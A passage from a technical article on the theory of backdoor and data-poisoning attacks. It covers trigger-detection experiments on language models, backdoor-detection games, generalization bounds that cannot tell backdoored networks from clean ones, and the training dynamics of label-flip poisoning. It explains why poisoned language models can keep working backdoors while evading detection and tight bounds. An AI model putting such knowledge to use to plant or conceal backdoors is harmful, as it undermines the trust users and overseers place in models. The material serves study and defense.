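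Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023, and a secret rule decided which sequences were triggers. A simple rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models told new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy under this rule, and defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule, which used a secret weight for every position, both the backdoored models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

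The theorem assumes that the defender has the labelled examples, so it does not help a defender who has never seen the trigger. It also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs the attack will use. Clean-label poisoning violates this condition, because the training set contains stamped images of birds while the attack uses stamped images of trucks.

Another approach is to check each input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker chooses a function and a data distribution, and an input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that disagrees with the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. The defender receives either the original function with a random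 input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it is.

A defender with unlimited computing time can be almost certain to win if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Class size therefore matters here too, but it determines when detection is possible, not how large the clean error is. For a network class with a VC dimension of 10⁸, ε would have to be well below 10⁻⁸. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, a broad model of efficient computation.

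A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that queries the suspect model at random related inputs and combines the outputs, so that a few corrupted inputs can't determine the result. The proofs assume nothing about the model, but they require the true labels to nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitable simple structure. This is a strong assumption, and it can't be made for labels of photographs of objects such as birds and trucks.

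### Random labels push the complexity to its maximum

In Kaneko's experiment with the harder rule, the models separated the triggers they had trained on from the other training sequences with 82% to 87% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new sequences. They had memorized examples without learning the rule. A class-wide bound must also hold for such networks, which is one reason its values are so large.

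*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that a convolutional network can memorize random labels. A small version of Inception, trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels in place of the true ones, fitted all 50,000 training labels and classified about 10% of test images correctly, which is chance. With the true labels and no regularization, the same architecture classified about 86% of test images correctly.

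A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum, so the standard bound is vacuous, as it was for the class of all four functions on two points. A better estimate of the complexity could reduce the value of about 145 computed for ResNet-18, but not below 1 if the class can fit random labels.

Considering only the networks that training returns on real data does not always solve this problem. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a linear counterexample. Each input combines a weak signal, which is the same for all inputs of a class, with a long random noise vector, which differs for every input. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

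With suitable constants, the signal contributes 4 to the margin of every input. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in a very high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so the margin is about 4 and the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise matches the copy stored in the weights, which adds 32 and gives a margin of 36.

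Suppose we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signal. The margins become 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies every reversed input. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is just as likely as the original. A uniform bound must hold on the reversed sample for every classifier that training might return, including this one, which has 100% error on that sample and close to zero population error. The bound must therefore be close to 1, even if it covers only classifiers that training returns on typical samples.

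Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point onto the other sphere, the network misclassified nearly all of them. In experiments on handwritten digits, norm-based bounds increased with training set size while the test error fell.

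Rademacher complexity limits the gap between sample error and population error in both directions, because reversing all the random signs leaves it unchanged. On the reversed sample, the sample error is far above the population error, so the complexity must be near its maximum. The bound is therefore also large for the gap a learner worries about, where the population error is above the sample error.

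Other forms of uniform convergence can still work. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a linear regression problem where the usual two-sided bounds fail, and shows that a bound restricted to small-norm predictors with zero training error explains why learning succeeds. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) instead applies uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained predictor and separately bounds the difference between the two.

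### What non-vacuous bounds certify

Bounds below 1 now exist for large networks, but most of them do not treat all networks in a class alike. A compression bound, for instance, favours networks with short descriptions. If a code fixed in advance describes a trained network in K bits, then with probability at least 1 − ξ,

population error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/ξ))/2N).

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* for GPT-2-sized models trained in a form that compresses well. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up by Lotfi and other colleagues, counts single tokens instead of whole documents as data and covers models as large as LLaMA2-70B. These guarantees apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural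 Networks* (2025) reports bounds below 1 for unmodified image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection than CIFAR-10.

A compression bound can give F and G different values because F must also store the backdoor, but the difference may be tiny. In a rough calculation, the 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern takes 9 bits, its position in a CIFAR-10 image about 10, and the target label 4, for a total of about 23 bits. If the rest of the network takes 20,000 bits, these 23 raise the bound by 0.02 percentage points at N = 50,000. Weights that implement the backdoor may need many more bits, but two clean networks can also differ in compressed length.

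For language models, the bounds usually apply to an average over the text distribution, such as the loss per token. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if the loss on each of those tokens changed by 20 bits, the average would change by only 0.00003 bits, so a tight bound on average loss is compatible with a working backdoor.

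### Following the training process

Predicting whether poisoned data will produce F or G requires analyzing how the network is trained. Li and Liu do this for a two-layer convolutional network with two classes, under poisoning that changes labels.

In their model, an image consists of P patches. One patch contains one of J possible features, whose sign gives the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger δ in k of the N training images and changes the labels of those images. The features have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the trigger. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and trains only the first layer.

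Each step moves the weights towards the vectors that appear in the training images. A given feature appears in about N/J images, while the trigger appears in k. If k‖δ‖² is much larger than N/J, the network therefore learns the trigger first and the features later. With high probability, it then has both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. The same network trained on clean data also reaches high clean accuracy, but its attack success rate stays near zero.

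This analysis distinguishes F from G, which class-wide bounds cannot do. Both networks belong to the same class and fit their training data, but they behave differently on triggered images because only one was trained on data containing the trigger. The analysis also explains why the network fits the poisoned examples, which the earlier bounds assume. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% poison, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five epochs, as the theory predicts.

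For a fixed trigger and number of features, k must grow in proportion to N, so the condition on k concerns the poisoning rate. Li and Liu found a different pattern in measurements on handwritten digits. They raised the rate in steps of one percentage point, and the table gives the lowest rate at which attack success exceeded 95%, with the number of poisoned images it implies.

| Training images | Lowest successful rate | Poisoned images |
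|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

Li and Liu note that larger training sets need a lower poisoning rate. The number of poisoned images hardly changes, which resembles the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found for language models. That number does not fully explain the attack's success, because 200 poisoned images in a training set of 2,000 gave only 69% success. The table is consistent with the theorem, whose condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

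The theorem's prediction about speed holds only roughly. The time needed to learn the trigger should be proportional to N/k, so five times as much poison should cut that time to a fifth. With 10,000 images, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% cut the time only by half, from 18 epochs to 9, measured until attack success stayed above 95%.

The assumptions are also far from practice. The theorem requires NP²J to be much smaller than √d, where d is the number of values in a patch. For N = 50,000, each patch would need more than 2.5 billion values even if P and J were both 1. A whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.
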